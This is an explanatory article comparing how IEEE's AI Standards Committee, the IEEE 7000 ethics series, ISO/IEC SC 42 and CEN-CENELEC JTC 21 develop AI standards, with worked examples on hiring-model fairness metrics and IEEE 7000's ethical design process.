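# The IEEE AI Standards Committee, the IEEE 7000 Series, ISO/IEC SC 42 and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

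## Who writes which AI standards

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product, formatting data, using a term or running a process. Most standards are voluntary, but a customer may write one into a contract, and a regulator may accept compliance as a sign that a company has met a legal duty. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) range from narrow ones, such as how to benchmark a server, to broad ones, such as how a company should govern its use of AI.

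Several bodies write AI standards. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that also publishes standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee called JTC 21. These bodies cover many of the same subjects and differ most clearly in who gets to vote.

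### How IEEE makes a standard

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), an arm of IEEE, produces all IEEE standards through the same process. Under its *Standards Board Operations Manual*, every project belongs to a standards committee, called the sponsoring committee, which supervises the work from start to finish and maintains the document after approval. IEEE has many such committees, and standards with neighbouring numbers can belong to different ones.

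Within six months of deciding to start a project, the committee must file a project authorization request (PAR), the document that fixes the project's scope. A review committee called NesCom examines the request and advises the IEEE SA Standards Board whether to approve it. The project then has a number that starts with "P" until publication, as in P3394. The PAR sets a four-year deadline. A committee that needs longer must ask for an extension, or the project faces withdrawal.

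When the committee files the PAR, it also declares who will vote. In an individual project, people cast their own votes but must disclose their employers. In an entity project, the voters are organisations, which can be companies, universities or government bodies. IEEE SA (2022) gives each entity one vote and requires at least three entities in the working group that writes the draft.

When the draft is ready, the committee invites interested parties to join a balloting group, whose membership closes once voting begins. Voters pay a fee to take part. A group of entities needs at least five members, and a group of individuals should have at least ten. No category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. An entity must declare that it is not knowingly paying for another voter's participation to sway the result.

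A draft standard passes only if at least three quarters of the balloting group return a ballot, fewer than 30% of those ballots are abstentions, and at least three quarters of the yes and no votes are yes. A "no" counts only if the voter attaches a comment explaining it. In a group of 40, for example, at least 30 must return a ballot. If exactly 30 do and eight of them abstain, 17 of the remaining 22 votes are enough to approve the draft. A standard can therefore pass with the support of less than half the group, although the drafters must first answer every comment and send substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the voters. Outsiders can comment during a 60-day public review but cannot vote.

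The last check is mainly procedural. According to the clause on committees in IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a second review committee, RevCom, checks whether the ballot shows consensus and whether the standards committee followed the rules, then advises the Standards Board. No government has to agree at any point. IEEE SA estimates that drafting takes from six months to more than three years and balloting from six months to more than a year. A published standard becomes inactive after ten years unless the standards committee has revised it.

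IEEE documents also differ in how strict they are. A "standard" contains requirements, a "recommended practice" contains recommendations, and a "guide" suggests approaches without recommending a particular one. All three go through the process above, and people commonly call them all standards.

### The AI Standards Committee

The IEEE Computer Society's sponsoring committee for AI is the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC). On 28 January 2021, the society announced that the committee would hold its kick-off meeting on 22 February, with Ansgar Koene as chair (IEEE Computer Society, 2021). The society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page lists Richard Tong as the current chair, Jeanine DeFalco as vice-chair and Randy Soper as secretary.

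IEEE SA gives C/AISC responsibility for standards that "enable the governance and practice of artificial intelligence", as these relate to machine learning, algorithms and the use of data. C/AISC's output is mostly technical, but its remit also covers governance.

By October 2026, IEEE SA listed 28 published C/AISC standards, more than half of them from 2025 or 2026. The oldest is a 2020 guide to federated machine learning, a way of training one model on data that stays with its separate owners. The guide predates the kick-off meeting, so C/AISC presumably took it over from another committee. Three more documents on the same technique followed. Others cover performance benchmarks for AI servers (2022), face recognition systems (2023), compiler interfaces (2025) and platforms for managing specialised language models (2026). A smaller group on conduct covers responsible AI licensing (2024),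 the evaluation of fairness in machine learning (2025) and the governance of AI within organisations (2026).

The pipeline is much larger. The IEEE Computer Society's *Active PARs*, a list of C/AISC's unfinished projects, had 73 entries in late October 2026:

| Stage or type | Projects |
|---|---|
| Entity projects | 48 |
| Individual projects | 25 |
| Still drafting | 54 |
| In or near ballot | 12 |
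| On a RevCom agenda | 7 |

Organisations cast the votes in about two thirds of C/AISC's current projects, many of which serve a single industry. Eight projects concern electric power, from image recognition for hazards on power lines to reinforcement learning for electricity dispatch, and all are entity projects. Another entity project specifies AI platforms for poultry farming.

Most of the projects on risk and ethics are individual projects. P3395 covers safeguards for AI models against risks including malicious use and "rogue AI's". P3396 is a framework for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. P3462 aims to keep generative models from contributing to child sexual abuse, and P3591 uses causal analysis to make decisions fairer and more likely to comply with antidiscrimination law. This division has exceptions. Risk management for generative AI (P3511)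 is an entity project, while the interface for language model agents (P3394), a technical subject, is an individual one. Work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, is growing, and nine of the 73 titles contain the word "agent" or "agentic".

C/AISC is not the only group within IEEE that writes AI standards. IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* includes many documents that appear on neither of C/AISC's lists. These include a 2010 standard on diagnostic reasoning in test equipment, a 2022 standard on safety assumptions for automated driving, and a 2022 recommended practice on datasets for medical AI.

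### The Global Initiative and *Ethically Aligned Design*

IEEE's work on AI ethics began earlier and outside any sponsoring committee. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Adam Newman, a senior director at IEEE SA, traced it to informal discussions in late 2015. The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems launched publicly in April 2016. Its founders wanted to get past both fear and uncritical admiration of the new technology, and to show that attention to ethical values could help innovation.

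The Initiative belongs to Industry Connections, an IEEE SA programme in which groups can explore a subject and publish reports without writing a standard. IEEE SA's *Background, Mission and Activities of The IEEE Global Initiative* describes the Initiative's two tasks, which were to write a report called *Ethically Aligned Design* and to suggest standards projects.

More than 100 experts wrote version 1 of the report, which IEEE released in December 2016 as a request for public comment. Its eight sections covered subjects such as law, personal data, autonomous weapons and methods for ethical design, and raised more than 80 issues, with candidate recommendations. The public sent over 200 pages of feedback. The Initiative grew to more than 250 people for version 2, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. They updated the original sections, added five new ones and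 brought the number of issues and candidate recommendations to more than 120.

The First Edition, which was the third version, was out by March 2019, when IEEE SA's *IEEE Initiatives in Autonomous & Intelligent Systems* (2019) featured it alongside an ethics certification programme, the forerunner of CertifAIEd. *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019), an article in IEEE's news publication The Institute, described a three-year process with feedback from thousands of experts. The First Edition set out high-level principles and practical recommendations, whereas the earlier versions had collected issues. Its eight general principles are human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence.

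IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* was never balloted as a standard, and nobody can conform to it as a manufacturer conforms to a test specification. But version 1 said that some of its content was expected to enter IEEE's formal processes, including standards development. The Initiative encouraged its members to propose projects based on their work, and the first eleven became P7000 to P7010, the start of the IEEE 7000 series. Their subjects included a process for handling ethical concerns during system design (P7000), transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias and metrics for human well-being (P7010). The Initiative could propose these projects but could not run them, because each needed an approved project authorization request (PAR) and a sponsoring committee, like any other IEEE project.

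The Initiative continues as Global Initiative 2.0. Its executive committee agreed on the new version in 2023, and IEEE SA set out a plan for a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". The aim is to move from reducing risks after the fact to building safety into the design and life cycle of AI systems, including generative AI. IEEE SA's *IEEE CAG Approvals* records that IEEE has since renewed the activity, which confirms only that the group may continue.

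### SC 42 and JTC 21

SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the committee through which ISO and IEC jointly write standards for information technology. JTC 1 resolved to create it in 2017, at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, and ISO and IEC completed its establishment the following month. Its members are countries, each represented by a national standards body such as ANSI in the United States, which also provides the secretariat. Participating members (P-members) vote, while observing members only follow the work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) gives the number of P-members as 40 in one place and 45 in another, and lists 25 observers and more than 800 experts, who draft the standards. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026),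 a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The best known is probably ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for organisations that develop or use AI.

JTC 21 is younger and has a more political task. CEN and CENELEC set it up after responding to a European Commission white paper on AI. It existed by October 2021, by which time SC 42 had appointed a representative to it (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Denmark's national standards body runs the secretariat. CEN-CENELEC asked the committee to adopt suitable international standards, particularly those of SC 42, and to write European ones that reflect European needs and support EU law. The secretariat told EU governments that participants come from more than 20 countries and include businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). Staff of the Commission's AI Office also take part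 in the working groups and assess whether the drafts meet the Commission's request. The national members of CEN and CENELEC then comment and vote on the drafts. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents and 35 in development. One of the 18 is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented as the first standard in support of the EU's AI Act.

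### Countries, companies and persons

An engineer at a software company who wants to influence an AI standard can join the balloting group and vote in an individual IEEE project. In an entity project, her employer votes, and she may cast the ballot as its representative. Neither she nor her employer has a vote in SC 42 or JTC 21, so she has to work through her national standards body and try to persuade the other people on its AI committee to adopt a national position close to her own.

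This partly explains the portfolios. A handful of organisations with a shared interest in poultry farming can take a standard through IEEE if they find a willing sponsoring committee and a balanced set of voters. A new SC 42 project normally has to pass a ballot of countries first, and SC 42 concentrates on what it calls horizontal standards, which apply across industries. IEEE's route is easier to enter and suits specialised subjects, but it gives less assurance about who supports the resulting standard. IEEE's balloting rules limit each category of interest to a third of the voters but set no such limit by country.

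National voting also commits the voters to the result, most strongly in Europe. Members of CEN and CENELEC must give every European standard the status of a national standard, an obligation printed on the cover of the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). An IEEE ballot places no comparable duty on any country, even if many of its companies voted yes. IEEE also has no vote in SC 42 because it is not a national body. ISO lists it as a category A liaison, an outside organisation that may contribute to the committee's work but not vote on it.

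## Technical and ethics standards inside IEEE

IEEE has no single committee for the 7000 series. Different parts of IEEE took on the Global Initiative's ethics projects, so a 7000 number does not show who wrote a standard. The main standards in the series, with the year in which the IEEE SA Standards Board approved each one, are:

| Standard | Year | Subject | Sponsoring committee |
|---|---|---|---|
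| 7000 | 2021 | Ethical concerns in system design | Software and Systems Engineering (C/S2ESC) |
| 7001 | 2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Intelligent Transportation Systems, with Robotics and Automation |
| 7002 | 2022 | Data privacy process | C/S2ESC |
| 7003 | 2024 | Algorithmic bias | C/S2ESC |
| 7005 | 2021 | Employers' handling of staff data | C/S2ESC |
| 7007 | 2021 | Ontologies for ethical robotics | Robotics and Automation |
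| 7009 | 2024 | Fail-safe design | Reliability Society, with C/S2ESC |
| 7010 | 2020 | Effects on human well-being | Systems, Man, and Cybernetics |
| 7012 | 2025 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) |
| 7014 | 2024 | Emulated empathy | SSIT |
| 7014.1 | 2026 | Emulated empathy in AI companions and assistants | SSIT |
| 7015 | 2026 | Data and AI literacy | C/AISC, with Learning Technology |

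Seven committees lead at least one of these twelve standards. C/S2ESC, which like C/AISC is a committee of the IEEE Computer Society, leads four. Besides the design process in IEEE 7000-2021, it leads IEEE 7002-2022, which has checklists for organisations to assess their own privacy practices, and IEEE 7005-2021, which covers how employers collect, store, share and destroy data about their staff.

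Some standards in the 7000 series are as technical as any from C/AISC. IEEE 7001-2021 defines measurable levels of transparency, so that an assessor can test how far an autonomous system complies. IEEE 7007-2021 sets out its concepts in formal logic. IEEE 7009-2024 gives methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms, and IEEE 7010-2020 uses existing well-being indices to assess how AI systems affect people.

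The closest thing IEEE has to an ethics committee belongs to its Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT). According to IEEE's *Protecting Online Data Privacy and Enabling Trust in Connected Technologies*, IEEE SA and SSIT set up the committee to bring a multidisciplinary perspective to standards. The committee's IEEE 7012-2025 standard reverses the usual order of online consent. A person offers a website or AI agent one or more standard privacy agreements from a list kept by an independent body, and the website or agent accepts one. Both sides then sign it and keep matching records. The Standards Board approved the standard almost eight years after it approved the project.

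IEEE 7014-2024 covers systems that imitate aspects of human empathy, and IEEE 7014.1-2026 extends it to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, co-pilots or assistants. The second standard took less than two years from project approval to final approval.

Eight of the Initiative's first eleven projects have become standards. The IEEE SA portfolio, which seems to date from about the start of 2025, listed two others as unfinished, P7004 on children's and students' data and P7008 on systems that nudge people's behaviour. It did not list P7006.

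Much ethics work is also numbered outside the 7000 series. SSIT's list, IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, includes a published standard on how governments buy AI (3119) and a project on AI systems that affect children (P2089.4). C/AISC's work on responsible AI licensing, fairness and child safety has numbers in the 2000s and 3000s. Within the series, SSIT has P7803, on sustainable smart cities, and C/AISC has P7804, on using AI agents to reduce food waste in schools.

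### 7000 numbers in the AI Standards Committee

C/AISC's one approved standard in the series, IEEE 7015-2026, defines the skills that people need to work with data and AI, at several levels of proficiency. Schools and employers can build courses around these skills, and governments can use the standard's indicators to check whether a literacy programme is working. The Computer Society's Learning Technology committee is joint sponsor. The Standards Board approved the document on 4 June 2026, nearly five years after approving the project. IEEE still labels it an "approved draft", as it does 7014.1.

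P7018 is closer to C/AISC's usual subjects. It would set requirements for generative pretrained models, the kind behind most chatbots, to reduce security risks and leaks of private data during development, deployment and use. It would also include metrics for qualities such as transparency and explainability. The IEEE Computer Society lists it as still being drafted.

Three other IEEE projects are closely related to this one. SSIT is working on P7022, which will set requirements and evaluation criteria for trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses. C/AISC has P3396, on evaluating AI risk and trustworthiness, and P3511, on managing the risks of generative AI. If all four are published, a company that deploys a chatbot will have four IEEE documents from two committees to compare.

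The three P7999 projects are about who inside an organisation checks the ethics of its AI work. C/AISC and SSIT sponsor them jointly, and all three are still in drafting:

- P7999 plans a base framework for ethics oversight in organisations of any size, at any stage of an AI system's life. It draws on existing ethically aligned design standards, so much of its material will presumably come from the 7000 series.
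- P7999.1 plans metrics for deciding whether a person is qualified to do this oversight. It will also recommend how to set up certification programmes in which people can specialise, for example in large language models or autonomous driving.
- P7999.2 plans metrics for certifying that an organisation follows standard procedures for ethics oversight. These include auditable parts of its quality management system and feedback on products already on the market.

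### CertifAIEd and the planned certification metrics

IEEE already has a certification programme for AI ethics, called CertifAIEd. It grew out of the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), which IEEE SA was promoting by 2019. CertifAIEd is part of IEEE's conformity assessment programme, which checks products and people against criteria. IEEE bases it on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It offers one certification for AI products and another for professionals.

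Three of those four subjects also have a standard in the 7000 series: transparency (7001), privacy (7002) and algorithmic bias (7003). But CertifAIEd has its own criteria, and a CertifAIEd mark for algorithmic bias does not show that a company has followed IEEE 7003.

The overlap with P7999 is clearest for individuals. An employee who reviews AI projects at a bank could seek CertifAIEd's professional certification now, and later a qualification based on P7999.1. The overlap is smaller for organisations, because CertifAIEd's product certification covers a particular system, such as the bank's credit-scoring model, whereas P7999.2 concerns the bank's procedures for overseeing all its AI. A bank with good procedures can still build a poor model, so one certificate could not replace the other.

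The P7999 projects cover writing standards but not certifying people against them. Their scopes do not mention CertifAIEd, so IEEE could use the finished metrics to update it, or another certifier could build a competing programme on them. Updating CertifAIEd would be simpler for employers, who would otherwise have to work out how two IEEE-based ethics qualifications differ.

### One hiring model and three documents on fairness

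The ethics and technical standards overlap most directly on algorithmic bias. IEEE 7003 came from the Global Initiative's side of IEEE, and IEEE 3198, on evaluating the fairness of machine learning, came from C/AISC. The Standards Board approved them nine weeks apart, in December 2024 and February 2025. A C/AISC project on causal fairness, P3591, is approaching its ballot.

Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants. The model selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, a difference of 20 percentage points. Their ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, so an applicant from group B is 60% as likely to be shortlisted as one from group A.

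**IEEE 3198** covers how to calculate fairness metrics. IEEE (2025) describes it as a method that categorises the causes of unfairness, presents the widely used definitions of fairness and specifies metrics for each. Its test cases set out the conditions and procedures for an evaluation. A developer would choose a definition, calculate the matching metric and follow the test procedure.

The choice of definition can decide the result. One common definition, demographic parity, calls for equal selection rates, and by that measure the model has a gap of 20 points. Another, equal opportunity, calls for equal selection rates among qualified applicants only. Suppose that 60 applicants in group A and 20 in group B have the experience that the job requires, and that the model makes these selections:

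| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the required experience | 42 of 60 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Without it | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Total | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Qualified applicants have a 70% chance in both groups, so the difference is now zero and the ratio is 1, although the model and its decisions have not changed. A method for calculating metrics does not determine which one matters for hiring. IEEE's description also gives no maximum acceptable gap. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but a company would have to find that number in the law.

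**IEEE 7003** covers how the developer handles bias throughout the work. The law firm DLA Piper summarises it as a set of processes to define, measure and mitigate bias in *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025). The IEEE working group that wrote the standard says the model centres on a "Bias Profile".

 

IEEE (2025) lists three elements of the standard, each relevant to the hiring model. The first is a set of criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias. The developer would have to ask whether these 200 applicants are a good test. Only 20 people in group B have the required experience, so changing one decision would change their selection rate by five percentage points.

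The second element is guidance on how to set and communicate the limits within which an algorithm is valid. If the company tested the model on applicants for office jobs, it should tell customers not to assume the results hold for warehouse jobs. The third is advice on managing users' expectations so that they do not misread the output. A recruiter might think a high score reflects something that causes good performance, when the model has only found a correlation in past hiring data.

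A company could use the two standards together by calculating its gap with a metric from IEEE 3198, then following the processes in IEEE 7003 to decide whether the test data were suitable, what to change and what to tell customers. But IEEE's descriptions do not connect the two standards, and a company that buys only one may not learn that the other exists.

**P3591** concerns why the gap arose. According to the IEEE Computer Society, it is meant to provide a standard way to map the causal relationships between a protected characteristic, such as race or gender, and an outcome. In the example, the model selects both groups at the same rate when experience is equal, which suggests that differences in experience explain the whole gap. If the model had selected group B at a lower rate at the same level of experience, the developer would look for a direct effect of group membership, or for a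 variable that stands in for it, such as a postcode.

The developer would then have to decide whether experience is a fair reason for the gap. Experience may be essential to the job, but if the company used to keep group B out of its junior positions, a model that rewards experience passes on that discrimination. P3591 is meant to provide criteria for choosing which variables to include, and methods for training the model and estimating the likelihood of illegal discrimination. It does not cover algorithms for removing bias from data, and its scope is "focused solely on legal compliance".

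This approach has a weakness: its causal map depends on assumptions, as noted in the project's scope. Two analysts who disagree about why group B has less experience could reach opposite conclusions from the same ratio of 0.6. The simpler metrics avoid that problem, but they can't be used to explain the gap.

A company could therefore, without contradiction, report a 20-point gap under one metric in IEEE 3198, follow every process in IEEE 7003 and conclude under P3591 that its model is probably lawful. A claim that a model "meets IEEE's fairness standard" means little unless the company names the standard and, for IEEE 3198, the metric and the result.

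### How the committees divide the work

No published rule appears to divide subjects between C/AISC and the committees behind the 7000 series. C/AISC's remit, the governance and practice of AI, is broad enough to include most of those subjects. The committees coordinate mainly through joint sponsorship, agreed project by project.

The P7999 projects are an example. According to SSIT committee notes (IEEE, 2024), IEEE staff and C/AISC were considering the projects in January 2024, and a staff member arranged a meeting between the officers of the two committees for 2 February. In June, according to the minutes (IEEE, 2024), SSIT's committee voted to become joint sponsor and Tyler Jaynes agreed to be the liaison. IEEE now lists Jaynes as chair of all three projects.

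The June minutes call the February meeting "beneficial" but record no division of work. The committees had still not held a follow-up by December, when a staff member was assigned to arrange one for January 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

Joint sponsorship is common at SSIT. IEEE lists seven such projects, three with C/AISC and one with each of four other committees. Setting up joint sponsorship takes some effort because SSIT needs a volunteer to act as liaison. During talks about P3422, a project on the metaverse, the project moved to a new committee, and SSIT had to arrange a meeting with that committee to discuss the idea again.

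People can also connect the committees informally. Ansgar Koene, the first chair of C/AISC, had also chaired the working group on algorithmic bias, as Horizon's *ieee p70003 standard on algorithmic bias is published* notes. But IEEE lists no joint sponsor for IEEE 7003 or IEEE 3198, although both sponsoring committees belong to the Computer Society. SSIT also does not list P7018 or P7022 as a joint project. Both projects are unfinished, so the two committees still have time to align their requirements for generative AI.

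## IEEE standards and ISO/IEC SC 42

IEEE has no vote in SC 42, but it has two formal ways to work with ISO and IEC. It can follow a committee's work and contribute to it through a liaison. Its partner standards development organisation (PSDO) agreement with ISO also allows it to offer a finished standard for adoption or write a new one jointly. IEEE has a liaison with SC 42, but IEEE 7000, its standard on ethics in system design, became an ISO/IEC standard through a different committee.

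### Category A liaison

ISO has three categories of liaison. Category A is for organisations that make "an effective contribution" to a committee's work, category B for those that only want information about it, and category C for those that do technical work in a single working group. SC 42 has 26 category A partners from outside ISO and IEC, including the European Commission, UNESCO and the World Trade Organization, so category A status does not give IEEE a special position.

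In practice, a liaison depends on one or two people. Under ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standing Document on Liaisons* (2021), a liaison representative attends the other body's meetings, reports back, shares documents and takes part in drafting. An IEEE representative could tell an SC 42 working group that a definition is wrong and propose a better one.

IEEE's own rules also limit what liaisons can do. IEEE SA calls a liaison from one of its committees to an outside body an "information conduit". The committee's coordinator may express only views that the committee has authorised or that follow its direction, and must follow a separate procedure to share a draft standard. An outside body's coordinator to an IEEE committee can join the discussion, but the role does not carry a vote.

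IEEE's liaison with SC 42 seems to have lapsed at least once. On 18 December 2020, ISO's list of SC 42's eight outside partners did not include IEEE. In *AI Watch*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) welcomed the "re-establishment" of IEEE's category A liaison. If that word is accurate, an earlier liaison had ended by December 2020 and a new one began within about two years.

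The number of partners may narrow this down. Summaries of SC 42's meetings mention four new outside partners between April 2021 and April 2022, which would bring the total to 12. But ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) put the number of category A liaisons at 13 in September 2022. The thirteenth may have been IEEE, although another organisation could have joined without the summaries mentioning it.

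Neither side seems to have explained the gap. JTC 1's committees ask every outside partner once a year whether it wants to continue, and check that it participates actively. Either side can end a liaison if they cannot resolve a problem. IEEE may have had nobody to do the work, which is as plausible as a dispute.

### The PSDO agreement

ISO developed the idea of partner organisations after pilot projects with American standards bodies. ISO (2004) described suitable partners as standards bodies with "multinational input and a global reach". ISO (2008) announced the agreement with IEEE after consulting ANSI, the US member of ISO. The agreement initially focused on intelligent transport systems, health informatics and information technology, which includes SC 42's work on AI.

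The agreement allows two kinds of cooperation. In an adoption, IEEE submits a completed standard for approval as an international standard. In joint development, experts from both sides write a single text, which both organisations must approve.

IEEE used to need an intermediary to have its standards adopted by JTC 1. Its committee for computer networks, for example, gave its published standards to BSI, the British national body, which submitted them to JTC 1 for fast-track approval. ISO's edition came out well after IEEE's, according to *Information on the ISO/IEEE Partner Standards Development Organization (ISO/IEEE PSDO) Cooperation Agreement* (Haasz and Thompson, 2008). Since 2008, IEEE has been able to submit documents to JTC 1 directly, though the member countries still vote on them.

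IEC has separate agreements with IEEE. Since October 2002, it has been able to adopt IEEE standards unchanged and publish them under both logos. In July 2008, the two organisations also agreed to develop standards jointly (IEEE SA describes both arrangements).

### IEEE 7000 as an ISO/IEC standard

IEEE 7000-2021 is the main example of an IEEE ethics standard that has been adopted internationally, as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022. It sets out a process for identifying the values a new system could affect and turning them into requirements that engineers can implement and test.

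Suppose a company plans to sell cameras that detect falls in care homes. It would work through five processes:

1. The company explores the context of use. It describes how the cameras would operate and whom they would affect, such as residents, night staff and visiting relatives.
2. It elicits and ranks values. The company asks these people what they could gain or lose, and looks at the system through several ethical theories, including ones based on consequences, duties and character. Residents might mention privacy and dignity, while relatives might care most about safety. The company then decides which values take priority.
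3. It derives ethical requirements. "Privacy" is too vague to build, so the company might decide that nobody may watch a resident's live video. The matching technical requirement could be that the camera analyses the video itself and sends out only an alert.
4. It designs the system around the risks to those requirements. A technician might be able to download stored images, for example, so the company could have the camera delete them within seconds, then test that it does.
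5. It manages transparency throughout the other four processes. The company keeps records of its decisions and explains to the people affected how it dealt with their concerns.

An assessor should be able to trace the deletion rule back to the residents' concern about privacy. Partly for this reason, Soler Garrido and colleagues thought compliance would be easy to verify. But compliance does not show that the company chose the right values. IEEE 7000 puts legal requirements first and leaves most other choices to its users. Another company could rank safety above privacy, let staff watch live video and still comply, if the law allowed it. The process also mostly covers the early stages of a project, so it offers little help to a company whose cameras start missing falls two years after installation.

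SC 7, JTC 1's subcommittee for software and systems engineering, handled the adoption of this process for ethical design. It is responsible for the 24748 series on managing a system's life cycle. SC 42 was already working on ethics, and in August 2022, the same year as the adoption, it published ISO/IEC TR 24368, an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI.

SC 7 was a natural choice, because IEEE 7000 applies to all kinds of systems and its IEEE sponsor, C/S2ESC, had worked with SC 7 for years. Their joint standards include ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 on software life cycles and 15288 on system life cycles. The adoption is good evidence that the PSDO agreement works between committees that know each other, but weak evidence of cooperation between IEEE and SC 42.

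The same pair may do more joint work on AI. *The IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter* (Galpin, 2026) lists a new C/S2ESC project, P26044, on what generative AI tools can do for software engineers. Its scope refers to 12207 and 15288, and its number and format suggest that SC 7 is involved. SC 42 does most of its joint work inside ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) describes joint working groups with five other committees, on subjects such as health and functional safety, but none with IEEE.

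Some people probably work on both committees. The IEEE Computer Society lists Xiaoqi Cao of Huawei as a member of C/AISC, and a Xiaoqi Cao from China was editing two SC 42 documents in 2022. If this is the same person, C/AISC has a member who knows SC 42's drafts well, although that gives C/AISC no formal say in them.

### Organisational governance

C/AISC and SC 42 have written separately about several of the same subjects. The overlap is greatest for governance and terminology, and smaller for robustness:

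| C/AISC | SC 42 | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2863-2026, governance | ISO/IEC 38507:2022 | Largely duplicate |
| IEEE 2863-2026, governance | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Complement |
| P3123, terminology | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Duplicate, and could conflict |
| IEEE 3129-2023 and 3168-2024, robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Complement |

IEEE 2863 and ISO/IEC 38507 are both for an organisation's governing body, such as a company's board. IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes principles for the board to consider and processes for applying them. ISO/IEC 38507 gives boards guidance on enabling and governing the effective, efficient and acceptable use of AI. SC 42 wrote it with SC 40, the subcommittee for IT governance, and also intended it for executives, auditors and public authorities.

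IEEE 2863 covers organisations that develop AI as well as those that use it, whereas ISO/IEC 38507 is mainly about use. IEEE 2863 also has case studies that show how to apply the processes when principles conflict. A board that wants to be open about how its fraud detection works without helping fraudsters avoid it may find a worked example more useful than a list of principles.

But a board that already follows ISO/IEC 38507 would probably find much of IEEE 2863 familiar. The IEEE Standards Board approved the project in February 2020 and the finished text in June 2026, more than four years after ISO/IEC 38507 came out. The scope changed during that time, and IEEE SA's earlier description included criteria such as safety and transparency, with steps for auditing, training and compliance. IEEE SA's current summary does not mention ISO/IEC 38507 or 42001, and both came out too early to cite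 the finished IEEE document.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, check its performance and correct problems. A board could use IEEE 2863 to decide what it wants from the company's AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 to organise the work. Of the two, only ISO/IEC 42001 is designed for certification, because IEEE 2863 is a recommended practice.

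### Certifying a management system or a product

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI systems, though it is easily mistaken for a certificate for the company's products. Suppose the care-home cameras miss 20 of 100 falls in a test. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether the company had measured this, who had decided whether it was acceptable and what the company had done next. If the answers were good, the company could pass even with that miss rate. An assessor certifying the product would instead compare the 80% detection rate with the rate the certification scheme requires.

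Product certification has a different weakness, because it applies to the product as the assessor examined it. If the company updates the cameras' software a month later, the detection rate could change and the old result might no longer hold. The management system should cover how the company tests and approves updates.

Independent certification bodies, not ISO or IEC, issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 agreed in autumn 2022 to ballot a project on requirements for these bodies. The project became ISO/IEC 42006. IEEE's CertifAIEd does not certify management systems, so it competes less directly with ISO/IEC 42001 certification than IEEE's governance guidance does with ISO/IEC's.

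### Terminology

ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic terms of AI for use in other standards and in communication between organisations. In 2019, one of SC 42's working groups replaced five definitions of "artificial intelligence" in the draft standard with one new definition. SC 42 published the standard in July 2022 and, in April 2023, supported a request to make it available for free.

C/AISC's P3123 would define AI and machine learning terms to help research groups communicate with each other and academics with practitioners. Galpin lists it among the new project authorisations of May 2026, nearly four years after ISO/IEC 22989 was published. P3123's scope does not mention that standard, whereas P26044's scope refers to the life cycle standards it builds on.

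P3123 has no public definitions yet, so only one side of the comparison is available:

| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 (paraphrased) | P3123 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | An engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for objectives set by humans | Not yet public |
| Machine learning | Using computational techniques to optimise a model's parameters, so that its behaviour reflects data or experience | Not yet public |

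A small difference in how standards define an AI system could have practical effects. ISO/IEC's definition is broad enough that a fairly simple forecasting program might meet it. If IEEE required a system to learn from data, a program with hand-written rules could count as AI under ISO/IEC's definition but not under IEEE's. A supplier who promised to test "all AI systems" would need to know which definition the contract used.

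Soler Garrido and colleagues found that ISO/IEC uses "unwanted" to describe harmful bias in its documents, while IEEE uses "unjustified" or "inappropriate". These terms differ slightly in meaning. For example, a car insurer may use a model to charge young drivers more because they have more accidents. Young drivers do not want that difference, but the insurer may be able to justify it. Their report recommended aligning the terms for bias, risk and transparency if Europe wanted to use both sets of standards together.

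P3123 could help with this if it adopted ISO/IEC 22989's definitions and added only the terms researchers still need. If it redefines the basic terms, engineers will have to check which vocabulary each standard uses.

### Robustness

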